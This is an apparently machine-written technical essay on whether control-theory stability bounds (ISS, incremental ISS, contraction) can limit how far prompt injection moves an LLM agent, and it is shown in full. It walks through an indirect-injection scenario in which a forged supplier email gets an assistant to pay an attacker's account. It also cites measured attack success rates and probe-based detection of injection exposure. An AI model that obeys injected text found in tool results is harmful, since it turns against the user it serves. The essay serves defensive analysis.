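# Can input-to-state stability bound how far prompt injection moves an LLM agent?

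## What does input-to-state stability guarantee, and what is an LLM agent?

Input-to-state stability (ISS) is a property from control theory, the mathematics of regulating systems such as aircraft and chemical reactors. A system is input-to-state stable if the effect of its starting point fades with time and its state stays within a distance of its resting point that depends on the size of the disturbances. For example, small gusts push an aircraft under a good autopilot only slightly off course, and the aircraft settles once the air is calm.

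Prompt injection, a term from computer security, is text meant to make a large language model (LLM) follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. It became more dangerous when developers began running LLMs as agents, which are programs that read web pages and email and act through other software. Anyone whose text reaches such an agent has some chance of steering it.

A control engineer can treat the attacker's text as a disturbance and ask for an ISS bound, a proof that a limited amount of hostile text can move the agent only a limited distance. No such proof appears to exist for LLM agents in general, but there are proofs for simpler sequence models and for agents whose surrounding software limits what they can do. How useful those results are for a deployed agent depends on what the bound requires.

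### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits one pass of the loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt written by its developer and a user prompt with the task. Some agents then fetch documents from a database, and some reason in writing about what to do next. The model produces a tool call, which contains a tool's name and parameters, and the software around the model executes the call. The software then adds the result to the context as text, and the loop starts again.

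The context is all the text the model receives as input for its next output. An ordinary program takes different kinds of input through separate interfaces, but an agent's context holds the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page in one sequence, separated only by text markers. Wang and colleagues class the prompts as trusted and the tool results as untrusted, but the model processes them all as one text, so an untrusted passage can imitate a trusted one. They attribute prompt injection to this lack of privilege separation.

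A user has an assistant that can read their email and send payments, and asks it to pay the invoices that arrived this week. The mail tool returns three invoices and a message in which a stranger writes that one of the suppliers has changed banks and gives a new account number. If the assistant pays the new account, the injection has worked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrived through a tool output. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the user prompt. The indirect kind is the concern here because the user is the victim.

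The assistant cannot ignore the mailbox, because it also contains the amounts and the genuine account numbers, and suppliers do sometimes change banks. Wang and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent, and they found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress the input that such tasks need. A useful bound therefore has to hold for an agent whose actions depend on its mail.

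### The inequality

Agents move in turns, so the version of ISS for discrete time applies. Write x(t) for the state of a system after t steps, u(t) for the disturbance at step t, and x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) for the rule that produces the next state. Bars denote size, and zero is the resting point, where the system stays if nothing disturbs it. The system is input-to-state stable if there are two functions, β and γ, such that for every starting state, every sequence of disturbances and every t

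|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u(s)| with s < t).

The function γ, called the gain, converts the largest disturbance so far into a permitted deviation. It must belong to class K, which means it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. Both γ(r) = 5r and γ(r) = √r qualify. Because γ is continuous and zero at zero, a small enough disturbance can cause only a small deviation. The disturbance may have to be much smaller than the deviation, though. With γ(r) = √r, a disturbance of 0.0001 may cause a deviation of 0.01.

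The function β bounds the effect of the starting point and must belong to class KL, meaning that at any fixed time it is a class K function of the starting distance, and for any fixed starting distance it falls towards zero over time. A typical example is β(r, t) = 3r × 0.9^t. The factor 3 allows for overshoot, so the state may get up to three times as far from rest as it started before it comes back.

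Some definitions use the larger of the two terms instead of their sum, as *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems* (Grüne and Kellett, 2014) does. The choice changes β and γ but not which systems qualify, because the sum of two non-negative numbers lies between the larger one and twice the larger one.

The proof fixes β and γ before the attacker picks the disturbances, so the bound covers even the worst sequence the attacker could find. The bound is deterministic. A low attack success rate in testing is weaker evidence, because it averages over only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

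In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, an informal overview, Sontag explains that the theory is concerned only with whether a gain exists, not with its value. He wanted a notion of stability that survives any smooth relabelling of the state and the input, and relabelling changes the numbers. A system with a gain of one million is therefore still input-to-state stable (ISS). For the email assistant, the size of the gain is what matters, so a proof of ISS alone would tell us little about how far prompt injection could move it.

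Aleksandr Lyapunov published his theory of stability in 1892, and it works well for systems that nothing disturbs. According to Sontag's *Nonlinear systems, Lyapunov stability, and Input to State Stability*, bringing persistent external inputs into that theory remained an open problem for nearly a century. Sontag (1989), in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) to prove a result about factoring the map from a system's inputs to its states. Sontag and Yuan Wang characterised ISS through Lyapunov functions in 1995, and Jiang and Wang (2001), in *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, extended the theory to discrete time.

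### A system with one number

Suppose the state is a single number and x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t). Applying the rule repeatedly gives

x(t) = 0.8^t x(0) + u(t−1) + 0.8 u(t−2) + 0.64 u(t−3) + …

If no disturbance exceeds d, the disturbance terms add up to at most d × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5d. So the system is input-to-state stable with β(r, t) = 0.8^t r and γ(r) = 5r. With disturbances up to 0.1, the state ends within 0.5 of zero wherever it began. The effect of a single disturbance of 1 shrinks to about 0.11 after ten steps.

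With 1.05 in place of 0.8, the same push of 1 grows to about 1.6 after ten steps and to more than 130 after a hundred. The state eventually passes any limit while the disturbance stays bounded, so no gain function can cover it. A system with a factor of exactly 1 also fails to be input-to-state stable, because its state is the running total of all disturbances so far. A single push stays forever, and a steady disturbance of 0.1 adds up to 10 after a hundred steps.

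A linear system that settles when left alone is also input-to-state stable, but a nonlinear one may not be. Sontag gives a continuous-time example in which the state changes at the rate −arctan(x) + u. Without a disturbance, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But because the arctangent never exceeds about 1.57, a constant disturbance of 2 overcomes the pull towards zero, and the state grows without limit. The system does satisfy a weaker condition, integral ISS, which uses the accumulated disturbance instead of its peak. That might be enough against an attacker who can send one email, but not against one who controls a page that the agent rereads at every turn, because the accumulated disturbance, and the bound with it, would keep growing.

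### Proving the bound without solving the system

Nobody can write out the future of a complicated system term by term as in the scalar example. Proofs usually go through an ISS-Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that measures how far the system is from rest. It is a non-negative function V of the state that satisfies two conditions:

α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|)

V(f(x, u)) − V(x) ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|u|)

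Here σ is a class K function, and α, α₁ and α₂ are class K functions that grow without limit. The upper line bounds V above and below by functions of the distance from rest. Under the lower line, V drops at each step by an amount that depends on the state, but the disturbance can offset some or all of that drop. For the scalar system, V(x) = |x| works, because |0.8x + u| − |x| ≤ −0.2|x| + |u|. V therefore falls whenever |x| is more than five times |u|, which gives the gain of 5.

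A system is ISS if and only if such a function exists. To derive the bound, one can rescale V so that V(f(x, u)) ≤ λV(x) + σ(|u|) for some λ below 1. Applying this inequality t times bounds the energy by λ^t V(x₀) + σ(‖u‖)/(1 − λ), where x₀ is the starting state and ‖u‖ is the size of the largest disturbance. The functions α₁ and α₂ then convert this bound on energy into a bound on distance.

The converse is harder to prove. An ISS system still settles under disturbances that are small compared with its current state, whatever pattern they follow. Sontag describes how this robustness lets one treat the disturbed system as a family of systems that all settle at a common pace, and by a classical theorem, one Lyapunov function works for the whole family. So if the bound is true, a suitable V exists, though the theorem gives no practical way to find it.

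Most of this theory assumes that the update rule f is continuous, which is doubtful for a language model. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and if it always picks the most probable token, an arbitrarily small change in its scores can change which one it picks. Grüne and Kellett proved that the equivalence also holds in discrete time for discontinuous rules. However, many papers require V to fall only when the state is large compared with the disturbance. That condition is sufficient for continuous rules, but Grüne and Kellett constructed a discontinuous system that satisfies it and is still unstable. Under a constant disturbance of 1, a state of 0.5 goes to 2, then 0.25, then 4, then 0.125, then 8. Each large state shrinks at the next step, but each small state jumps further out than the one before. A Lyapunov argument for an LLM agent should therefore check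 small states too.

### Comparing two runs

Input-to-state stability, as described so far, measures distance from a resting point, which an agent doesn't have. As the email assistant works through a list of invoices, its state should change in response to the user's request and the genuine mail, and on a busy day it should end up far from where it started. It makes more sense to measure distance from the clean run, meaning what the same assistant would have done with the same request if the stranger's message had not been there.

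Incremental ISS is the version of the property for this comparison. Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, developed it to study the stability of trajectories relative to one another instead of relative to an attractor. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, state it in discrete time. For any two runs x and y of one system, with inputs u and v,

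|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u(s) − v(s)| with s < t).

Here u and v stand for everything the system takes in, the genuine mail included. Mail that is the same in both runs cancels, however much of it there is and however strongly the assistant reacts to it. Only the difference between the inputs counts. The attacked run and the clean run also begin in the same state, so β drops out and leaves

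drift ≤ γ(size of the injected difference).

This is the bound needed for the question about prompt injection. The function β still matters after the attack. If the two inputs don't differ after the stranger's message, we can treat the following step as the new starting time, and from then on β forces the two runs to converge. Defining "size" and "distance" for text is a separate difficulty.

According to *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016), the idea that all runs of a system should converge goes back to work by the German mathematicians Trefftz and Reissig on forced oscillators, whose motion also never comes to rest.

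### Contraction

The usual way to prove incremental ISS is through contraction. A system is contracting if, under identical inputs, the distance between any two states after each step is at most c times the distance before it, for some fixed c < 1. Stefan Banach studied maps of this kind in 1922, and Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine turned contraction into a method for analysing nonlinear systems in 1998. Bounding drift also requires the update rule to be Lipschitz in its input, which means that changing the input by some amount, with the state held fixed, changes the next state by at most L times that amount.

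Let e(t) be the distance between the two runs, and let d be the largest difference between their inputs. Then

e(t+1) ≤ |f(x(t), u(t)) − f(y(t), u(t))| + |f(y(t), u(t)) − f(y(t), v(t))|

e(t+1) ≤ c e(t) + L d

e(t) ≤ c^t e(0) + L d (1 + c + c² + …) = c^t e(0) + L d / (1 − c).

That is incremental ISS with gain L/(1 − c). *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) gives the continuous-time counterpart, where the gain is the Lipschitz constant divided by the contraction rate.

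According to the formula, a defender could lower the gain by reducing L or c. A smaller L reduces the immediate effect of each email, including genuine ones, and an assistant with L = 0 would never learn what it owes. A smaller c makes whatever enters the state fade faster. The gain is very sensitive to c when c is close to 1. With L = 1, the gain is 5 at c = 0.8, 100 at c = 0.99 and 1,000 at c = 0.999, so the bound for a system that only just contracts is valid but probably too large to be useful.

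Some definitions let two runs move apart for a while before they converge. *React to Surprises* (2025), a paper on neural-network controllers, defines a system as contracting if the distance between two runs eventually decays at a fixed rate, up to an initial overshoot factor. The argument above still works with small changes, and the gain is multiplied by the overshoot factor. For differentiable systems, Tran and colleagues proved that this looser property is equivalent to step-by-step contraction under a suitable measure of distance, which can vary from place to place and over time.

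That freedom can make an unstable system appear to contract. Under the unstable rule x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t), the real distance between two runs grows by 5% at each step. But if the scale used to measure distance reads 10% lower at each step than at the one before, the measured distance is multiplied by 0.945 each time and shrinks. Tran and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the scale never fall below a fixed positive level. A scale that meets this requirement can still give loose bounds if it is very uneven, because the steady-state bounds in the tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) all depend on the ratio between the scale's upper and lower limits. A proof that some LLM contracts "in a suitable metric" would need to include that ratio to bound drift in ordinary units.

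### When the agent changes its own inputs

The derivation treats the inputs as independent of what the system does, but an agent's actions partly determine its later inputs. Once the attacked assistant has paid the wrong account, the bank sends a confirmation that never appears in the clean run, and a day later the real supplier may write to complain. The inputs to the two runs then differ by more than the attacker's message.

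Control theory handles this by treating the assistant and its surroundings as two systems that feed each other. Davydov and Bullo note that such a network contracts if a certain matrix of gains is stable. Its diagonal entries are the contraction factors of the parts, and its other entries are the strengths of the connections between them. In discrete time, the matrix is stable if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Suppose both parts contract with factor 0.8. If each acts on the other with strength 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9, so the whole system contracts, but more slowly than its parts. If the strength rises to 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1 and contraction is no longer guaranteed, even though neither part has changed.

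A bank balance is a running total, so the effect of a payment does not fade over time. Its factor is exactly 1 rather than 0.8, as in the borderline case of the scalar system. Davydov and Bullo point out that systems with conserved quantities cannot contract, because their trajectories always depend partly on where they began. If the state includes the account, the email assistant and its surroundings fail the test however well the language model behaves. Leaving the account out may make a bound possible, but that bound would not cover the payment.

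## What would be the state, the input and the drift of an LLM agent?

An ISS bound for prompt injection relates the size of an injected text to the distance between two runs of an agent. For an aircraft, the analogous quantities have natural measures, because the state consists of positions and velocities and a gust has a speed. For an LLM agent, the analyst has to choose the measures, and that choice can make the bound false, trivially true or informative.

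### Candidates for the state

The state of a system is the information that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do. *A mathematical approach to resilience* (2020) describes one extreme in which the state is the complete history of inputs, and another in which the system has no memory and reacts only to its current input. An LLM agent combines the two. The model has no memory and computes each output from the text it receives, while the software around it stores the history and sends it back to the model at the next call.

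In *AgentSys*, which proposes a defence based on managing the agent's memory, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write the context after round k, with the latest action and its result appended, as

c(k) = c(k−1) followed by the new turn.

The context is an obvious candidate for the state because it holds everything the model reads, but an agent whose context only grows cannot satisfy incremental ISS if distance is measured by edit distance. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose the email assistant's context contains the stranger's message in the attacked run but not in the clean run, and both contexts receive the same text from then on. Appending the same text to both leaves their edit distance unchanged, so it stays equal to the length of the message. Incremental ISS requires the distance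 to shrink toward zero once the inputs match, so it fails here even if the model ignores the message completely.

A message that stays in the context also has more chances to influence the agent. Wen and colleagues ran undefended agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. In four-round tasks, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the injected text first appeared in round one, 15.38% in round two, 5.88% in round three and 0% in round four. They attribute this to the model rereading the text at every decision, though a late injection also has fewer actions left to influence. Deployed agents have a limited context, and software that drops the oldest text will eventually remove the message, but whatever the assistant wrote under its influence may stay longer.

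Cached activations are a second candidate for the state. A transformer, the design behind most LLMs, computes vectors for each token it reads and stores some of them to avoid repeating the work. Ordinary distances apply to these vectors, and two texts that the model treats alike may have similar activations. For a fixed model, the cache contains no information beyond the context and grows with it. An inserted message also shifts the position of every later token, so comparing runs with and without the message requires choosing which vectors to match.

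A recurrent model avoids both problems by carrying its memory in one vector of fixed size, which it updates at each token. The update has the form x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) that control theory assumes. *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) analyses forgetting in such networks and leaves out the map from state to output because it has no effect on the network's memory. In an agent, that map does affect memory, since the output returns as part of the next input.

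None of these candidates covers what the agent stores elsewhere. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the user's prompt and the sequence of actions and observations from a persistent memory and from the environment. The memory lasts across tasks and sessions and may hold user preferences or summaries of conversations. If the stranger's account number gets into it, the assistant may misdirect a payment next month, in a conversation that contains no hostile email. The environment includes files, shopping carts and bank balances. If the definition of the state omits either memory or environment, two runs can have the same state but different futures. A complete state has to combine context, memory and environment, so it includes running totals such as the balance, which do not contract.

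In the model of Siu and colleagues, the LLM samples each action at random and the environment may respond unpredictably. Two clean runs of the email assistant can therefore differ even with equal starts and equal inputs, which the incremental inequality does not allow. One remedy is to give both runs the same random draws and treat the draws as a shared input. Another is to use the probability distribution over states as the state. The distribution is better suited to a claim about how often an attack works, because the distance between individual runs can depend on how one pairs the draws.

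### How large is an injection?

Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding, so one could measure an injection by how far it moves the embeddings. This is the closest match to a disturbance in control theory. But tokens with similar uses tend to have close embeddings, even when swapping them has serious consequences. For example, replacing a 3 with an 8 in an account number can redirect a payment. The comparison also runs token by token, so if a message appears in only one run, its tokens have no counterparts in the other unless someone adds filler there.

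Edit distance can measure added text. An added message of 60 tokens has size 60, and a changed digit has size 1 if the digit is its own token. Counting adversarial tokens gives the same numbers when the attacker can only add or replace text, and software can enforce a limit on that count by truncating long emails. Counting corrupted documents suits an attacker who controls few pages but can write anything on them. But a bound for one corrupted document has to cover every text that would fit in it.

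ISS measures a disturbance by its largest size at any one step. If the assistant reads one email per turn, ten hostile emails of 60 tokens each have size 60, the same as one, so the attacker can spread an instruction over several messages without increasing the measured size. A sum would count all ten emails, giving 600.

None of these measures depends on who wrote the text or what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues stress that the same instruction to delete a file can be legitimate cleanup or an attack, depending on who issued it and for what task. A small gain therefore also limits the response to genuine mail, such as a real notice that a supplier has changed banks, which is about as long as a forged one. The usual remedy in control theory, as *Robustness of sequential circuits* notes, is to separate inputs from disturbances and require robustness only against the disturbances, but the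 assistant's mailbox delivers both through the same channel.

A gain function also presupposes that small injections have small effects, which is a matter for measurement.

### How far has the agent drifted?

Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. One measure of drift is the total variation distance between the two runs' distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. It runs from 0 to 1 and registers a shift before any action changes. However, a small bound per token can still allow a large difference over a whole text. If an attack can change each token's distribution by 0.01, the distributions over texts of 100 tokens can differ by up to 0.63. Experiments on looping models also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has no upper limit.

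Wen and colleagues compare whole traces. They write τ for the clean trace and τ′ for the trace of the same request when a tool result contains injected text, and they say that an injection occurs when

Δ(τ, τ′) > 0,

where Δ measures divergence in the sequence of actions or of observations. They distinguish attacks that change which tools the agent calls from attacks that change the data it passes to them. The misdirected invoice is of the latter kind, because the assistant calls the payment tool in both runs and only the account number differs. A Δ that compared only the names of tools would be zero.

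The definition uses only whether Δ is positive, but an ISS bound needs the size of Δ, for example the number of actions that differ. Read literally, the definition also counts the injected tool result as a divergence in observations, so an agent that ignored the injected text would still have drifted. Counting only differences in actions avoids this. But an assistant that warns its user about a suspicious email also departs from the clean trace, so a bound on Δ would treat the warning as drift.

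Harm would be the most relevant measure. One could count the money that reaches the wrong account, which is zero for the warning and possibly large for a single changed digit. But harm depends on circumstances outside the trace. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the same database query is an inventory check when one person initiates it and unauthorised access when another does. Their framework therefore relies on oracle functions, which specify what a perfect checker would have to know, such as which input caused an action and whether the action serves the user's objective. They do not claim that anyone can compute these functions perfectly.

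### A changed state with unchanged behaviour

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that an agent's state and behaviour do not move together, so the difference between bounding one and bounding the other matters. They ran eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo tasks and recorded a vector of activations just before each reply. They labelled a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injected attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. Then they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to tell exposed turns from the rest.

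The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were not in its training data. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random exposed turn above a random unexposed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Untrained probes with random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59.

These scores pool runs in which the attack succeeded with runs in which it failed, but the success rates show that the traces cannot depend on compliance. GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model, complied with only 0.4% of the attacks that reached it, and with 1.7% in the banking tasks, where it did worst. If its activations changed only when an attack succeeded, a probe would score about 0.51, but the actual score was 0.949. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, a probe for exposure scored 0.976, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed scored between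 0.825 and 0.891, depending on the test set.

A high score shows that the exposed and unexposed states are easy to separate, but even a small displacement can make them so if its direction is consistent. The score therefore doesn't measure the gain from injected text to hidden state. It does show that the state can move without the agent obeying the text, so a bound on the state would have to allow for harmless movement.

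Some of that movement is useful for detecting attacks. Dong and colleagues built a defence that inserts a short warning into the model's reasoning whenever the probe detects exposure. In difficult settings it cut the attack success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero, while success on clean tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. The defence depends on the attack changing the hidden state. A model whose state hardly moved might be safe for that reason, but it would also have less information for recognising an injection.

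Recognising the risk did not guarantee safety either, so the property to bound is what the agent does. The team had another LLM review 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged exposure in Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of them, the model's written reasoning identified the risk but the model failed to defend against it in that turn. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never considered the risk.

### Bounding the output

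Control theory has a version of ISS for this purpose. Sontag and Wang, in *Notions of Input to Output Stability*, consider an output y(t) = h(x(t)), which may reveal only part of the state, and require

|y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u(s)|).

If the output y is the whole state, this is ordinary ISS. For an agent, y would be its actions or their cost, and the incremental version would compare the outputs of two runs.

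The function β still depends on the starting state, because the output can be normal while the state is disturbed. Sontag and Wang illustrate this with a controller that holds a quantity at zero against an unknown constant force. With everything else at rest and a force of 1, the output is ½t²e^(−t), which starts at zero, rises to about 0.27 at time 2 and then decays toward zero. A hostile email can have a similarly delayed effect. If it contains an instruction to use the new account from next month, the assistant's actions this month match those in the clean run exactly.

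A stricter property replaces |x(0)| with |y(0)| and so excludes such delayed effects. Sontag and Wang prove that the weaker property does not imply the stricter one. They also prove that a system has the weaker property exactly when it has a larger output that satisfies the same bound and never exceeds a limit set by that output's starting value and the inputs. For an agent, the larger output might count pending instructions as well as completed actions.

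Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026), in *State-space fading memory*, add a memory kernel w to the incremental output bound:

|y₁(t) − y₂(t)| ≤ β(|x₁(0) − x₂(0)|, t) + γ(largest w(t−s) |u₁(s) − u₂(s)|).

The kernel starts no higher than 1 and falls towards zero, so an old difference between the inputs counts for less than a recent one. In discrete time, the scalar system x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) satisfies such a bound with a weight of 0.9^k for a disturbance k steps after its first effect, and a gain of 9 instead of 5. At k = 20, a disturbance of 1 contributes about 1.1 to the bound. For an agent, a kernel would show how many turns a single hostile email can continue to matter.

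The states of two runs can converge while their outputs stay different. *Input/Output Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets* (Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh, 2006) uses the rule x(t+1) = ½x(t) + u(t) and rounds the state to −4, 0 or 4, with a boundary at 2. Under a constant input of 1, a run that starts at 0 approaches 2 from below, and one that starts at 4 approaches it from above, so the first keeps outputting 0 and the second 4. An LLM that always picks its most probable token rounds in a similar way. Its activations in two runs could converge while it kept writing different tokens, and in an agent those tokens would make the two runs diverge again.

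### A bound that every deterministic agent satisfies

Suppose no two states are more than a distance D apart, and any two different inputs are at least one unit apart. Edit distance and counts of tokens or documents all meet the condition on inputs. Choose the gain γ(r) = Dr, which is continuous, increasing and zero at zero. If the inputs of two runs have differed at any step before t, the largest difference is at least 1, and so

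γ(largest |u(s) − v(s)|) ≥ D ≥ |x(t) − y(t)|.

The incremental inequality holds whatever the system does. If the inputs have been identical, the gain term is zero and the inequality becomes

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t).

In this setting, incremental ISS means only that runs converge under identical inputs. For systems with continuous inputs, by contrast, *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) notes that incremental ISS implies this kind of convergence but the converse fails in general.

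The drift bound does not even require convergence, because the attacked and clean runs start in the same state. Suppose the email assistant controls an account with £10,000 and drift is the amount it misdirects. The gain γ(r) = 10,000r is then valid for an assistant that sends the whole balance to any stranger who asks.

In continuous systems, the condition at zero limits the effect of very small disturbances, but text has no arbitrarily small changes. Measuring changes by embedding distance does not help, because a finite vocabulary has a smallest distance m between two different embeddings, so γ(r) = Dr/m is again a valid gain. The limits on context and balance also keep D finite. Relaxing the definition makes it even easier to satisfy. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes a "practical" version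 of incremental ISS that adds a constant to the right-hand side. If that constant is D, every system qualifies, including those whose runs never converge.

A useful theorem for an agent must therefore give the gain for small whole numbers of corrupted documents. An example would be a theorem that one corrupted document can misdirect at most £50 of the £10,000.

Convergence under identical inputs is still a demanding condition on how the agent recovers. If different states are also at least one unit apart, two runs must be in the same state once β(D, t) falls below 1. After some fixed number of steps N, the state can depend only on the last N inputs. Ortega and Rossmannek distinguish state forgetting, where runs converge from any two starting states, from input forgetting, where they need to converge only from states that some history of inputs could have produced. Input forgetting is enough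 for prompt injection, because the attacked and clean runs both reach their states through such histories.

### Earlier attempts to bring stability to software

Computer scientists and control theorists met these difficulties before LLM agents existed. Tarraf and colleagues studied systems whose inputs and outputs come from finite sets of symbols, and they added up differences over time instead of taking the largest. They call a system incrementally stable if, for any two runs, the total output difference is at most γ times the total input difference plus a finite amount. The trivial gain no longer works, because a single changed input could alter every later output and make the total output difference grow without limit. They give the example of catastrophic encoders in error-correcting codes, for which finitely many differences in the transmitted symbols can correspond to infinitely many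 differences in the decoded data.

They also showed that changing the distances between symbols does not affect whether such a gain exists, because any two distance measures on a finite set differ by at most a constant factor. The value of the gain does change, so a figure for an agent means little until we fix how to measure input and drift.

A transducer is a machine that turns one string of symbols into another. *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (Henzinger, Otop and Samanta, 2014) calls a transducer K-robust if the distance between two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. In one of the paper's examples, changing the first letter of the input from a to b changes every letter of the output from a to b. If distance is the number of differing letters, an input difference of 1 causes an output difference equal to the string's length, so no K works for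 all lengths. An email that tells an assistant to handle all later invoices differently would have the same effect.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide K-robustness for all transducers, even deterministic ones. They found a polynomial-time method for machines that write exactly one letter for each letter they read, given suitable distances. If such a machine can produce different outputs for the same input, the problem can become undecidable again, depending on how one compares sets of outputs.

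The closest relative of ISS for software comes from Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, which deals with systems that combine software and physical parts. The designer chooses an input cost I, which is zero when there is no disturbance, and an output cost O, which is zero for the intended behaviour. The system must satisfy

O(t) ≤ max over s ≤ t of μ(γ(I(s)), t − s) + ρ.

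Here γ converts the cost of a disturbance into a permitted deviation, μ shrinks that deviation as time passes after the disturbance, and ρ is a constant that is zero in the strict version. The output cost need not be a distance between states. It could be the money that the assistant misdirects, and a harmless warning to the user could have an output cost of zero. Rungger and Tabuada note that the closest earlier definitions for discrete systems kept deviations proportional to disturbances but did not require the effect of a single disturbance to disappear. *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems*, a related abstract by Tabuada on purely discrete systems, requires that effect to disappear within finitely many steps.

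When finite-state machines describe the system and its costs, an algorithm can check this kind of robustness in time polynomial in the number of states, and another can construct a controller that enforces it. But an LLM with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible contexts of only ten tokens, so nobody can apply the method to it by listing its contexts.

The method may still apply to a simplified description of the agent. Rungger and Tabuada prove that a bound carries over from an abstract system to a real one if the abstract system can match every behaviour of the real one with no higher input cost and no lower output cost. Their systems may have several possible next states, so an abstract agent could contain a model that can request any action. If the surrounding software still kept the output cost within the bound, the bound would hold for the real agent whatever the LLM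 wrote.

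## When is a recurrent language model contractive?

If the model can request any action, the surrounding software alone has to bound how far an injection moves the agent. A contractive language model would supply part of that bound. Recurrent networks are the easiest place to look for one, because their state is an explicit vector with a fixed update rule f. Anyone with the weights can check whether f brings two states closer together.

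Control engineers developed such checks because they train recurrent networks to imitate tanks, reactors and ovens, and want each network to settle whenever the real plant does. In *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) point out that the gain of an incrementally ISS network also bounds its response to adversarial inputs.

### Conditions on the weights

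The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is one of the simpler designs. Each entry of its state becomes a weighted average of its old value and a new candidate:

x(t+1) = z x(t) + (1 − z) tanh(W u(t) + U (f x(t)) + b)

The gates z and f each contain a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state, and the network recomputes them at every step from the input and the state. The gate z sets how much of the old state survives, and f sets how much of it enters the candidate. The values of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so a GRU state that starts in this range stays there whatever the weights. ISS also requires the effect of the starting state to fade.

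Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, proved that a GRU is ISS if

‖U‖ F < 1,

where F is the largest value f can reach and ‖U‖ is the largest row sum of U, taken over absolute values. The old state contributes at most ‖U‖F|x| to the candidate. Its share of the next state is then at most (z + (1 − z)‖U‖F)|x|, and for any z below 1 this factor is below 1 exactly when ‖U‖F is. The theorem assumes inputs between −1 and 1. Without a limit, an input could push z arbitrarily close to 1, and the old state would hardly fade. A language model can meet the assumption by rescaling, because a finite vocabulary has finitely many embeddings.

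Comparing two runs is harder because the gates read the state. Two runs in different states have different gates, and so they keep different fractions of what they remember. For a GRU that starts with all entries between −1 and 1, the condition for incremental ISS is

‖U‖ (F + ¼‖U_f‖) < 1 − ¼ ‖U_z‖ (1 + R)/(1 − Z).

Here U_f and U_z are the matrices that multiply the state when the gates are computed, Z is the largest value of z, R is the largest value of the candidate, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the function that computes the gates. Suppose ‖U‖ = 0.5, ‖U_f‖ = 0.4, ‖U_z‖ = 0.2, F = 0.7 and R = 0.6. The left side is 0.4. If z never exceeds 0.8, the right side is 0.6 and the condition holds. If z can reach 0.95, the right side is −0.6 and the condition fails. A GRU that can keep 95% of an entry from one token to the next has a long memory, so the test tends to reject long-memory networks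 unless their gates hardly depend on the state.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a state in two parts, a cell c that stores information and a hidden vector h that the rest of the network reads:

c(t+1) = f c(t) + i tanh(W u(t) + U h(t) + b)

h(t+1) = o tanh(c(t+1))

It has three gates, f, i and o, with largest values F, I and O. An early condition for ISS, from Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, requires both (1 + O)F and (1 + O)I‖U‖ to be below 1. The formula that bounds the gates never gives less than ½, so F has to be below ⅔. A cell then keeps less than 2% of its content directly over ten tokens. Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, replaced this with the milder requirement

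F + O I ‖U‖ < 1,

which allows F close to 1 if the feedback through U is weak. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, dropped the factor O by measuring the state by its largest entry, which leaves fewer weights to control during training.

For incremental ISS, Terzi and colleagues follow two distances, one between the cells of the two runs and one between their hidden vectors. A two-by-two matrix bounds the next pair of distances in terms of the current pair:

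first row: F, α

second row: O F, α O + ¼ H ‖U_o‖

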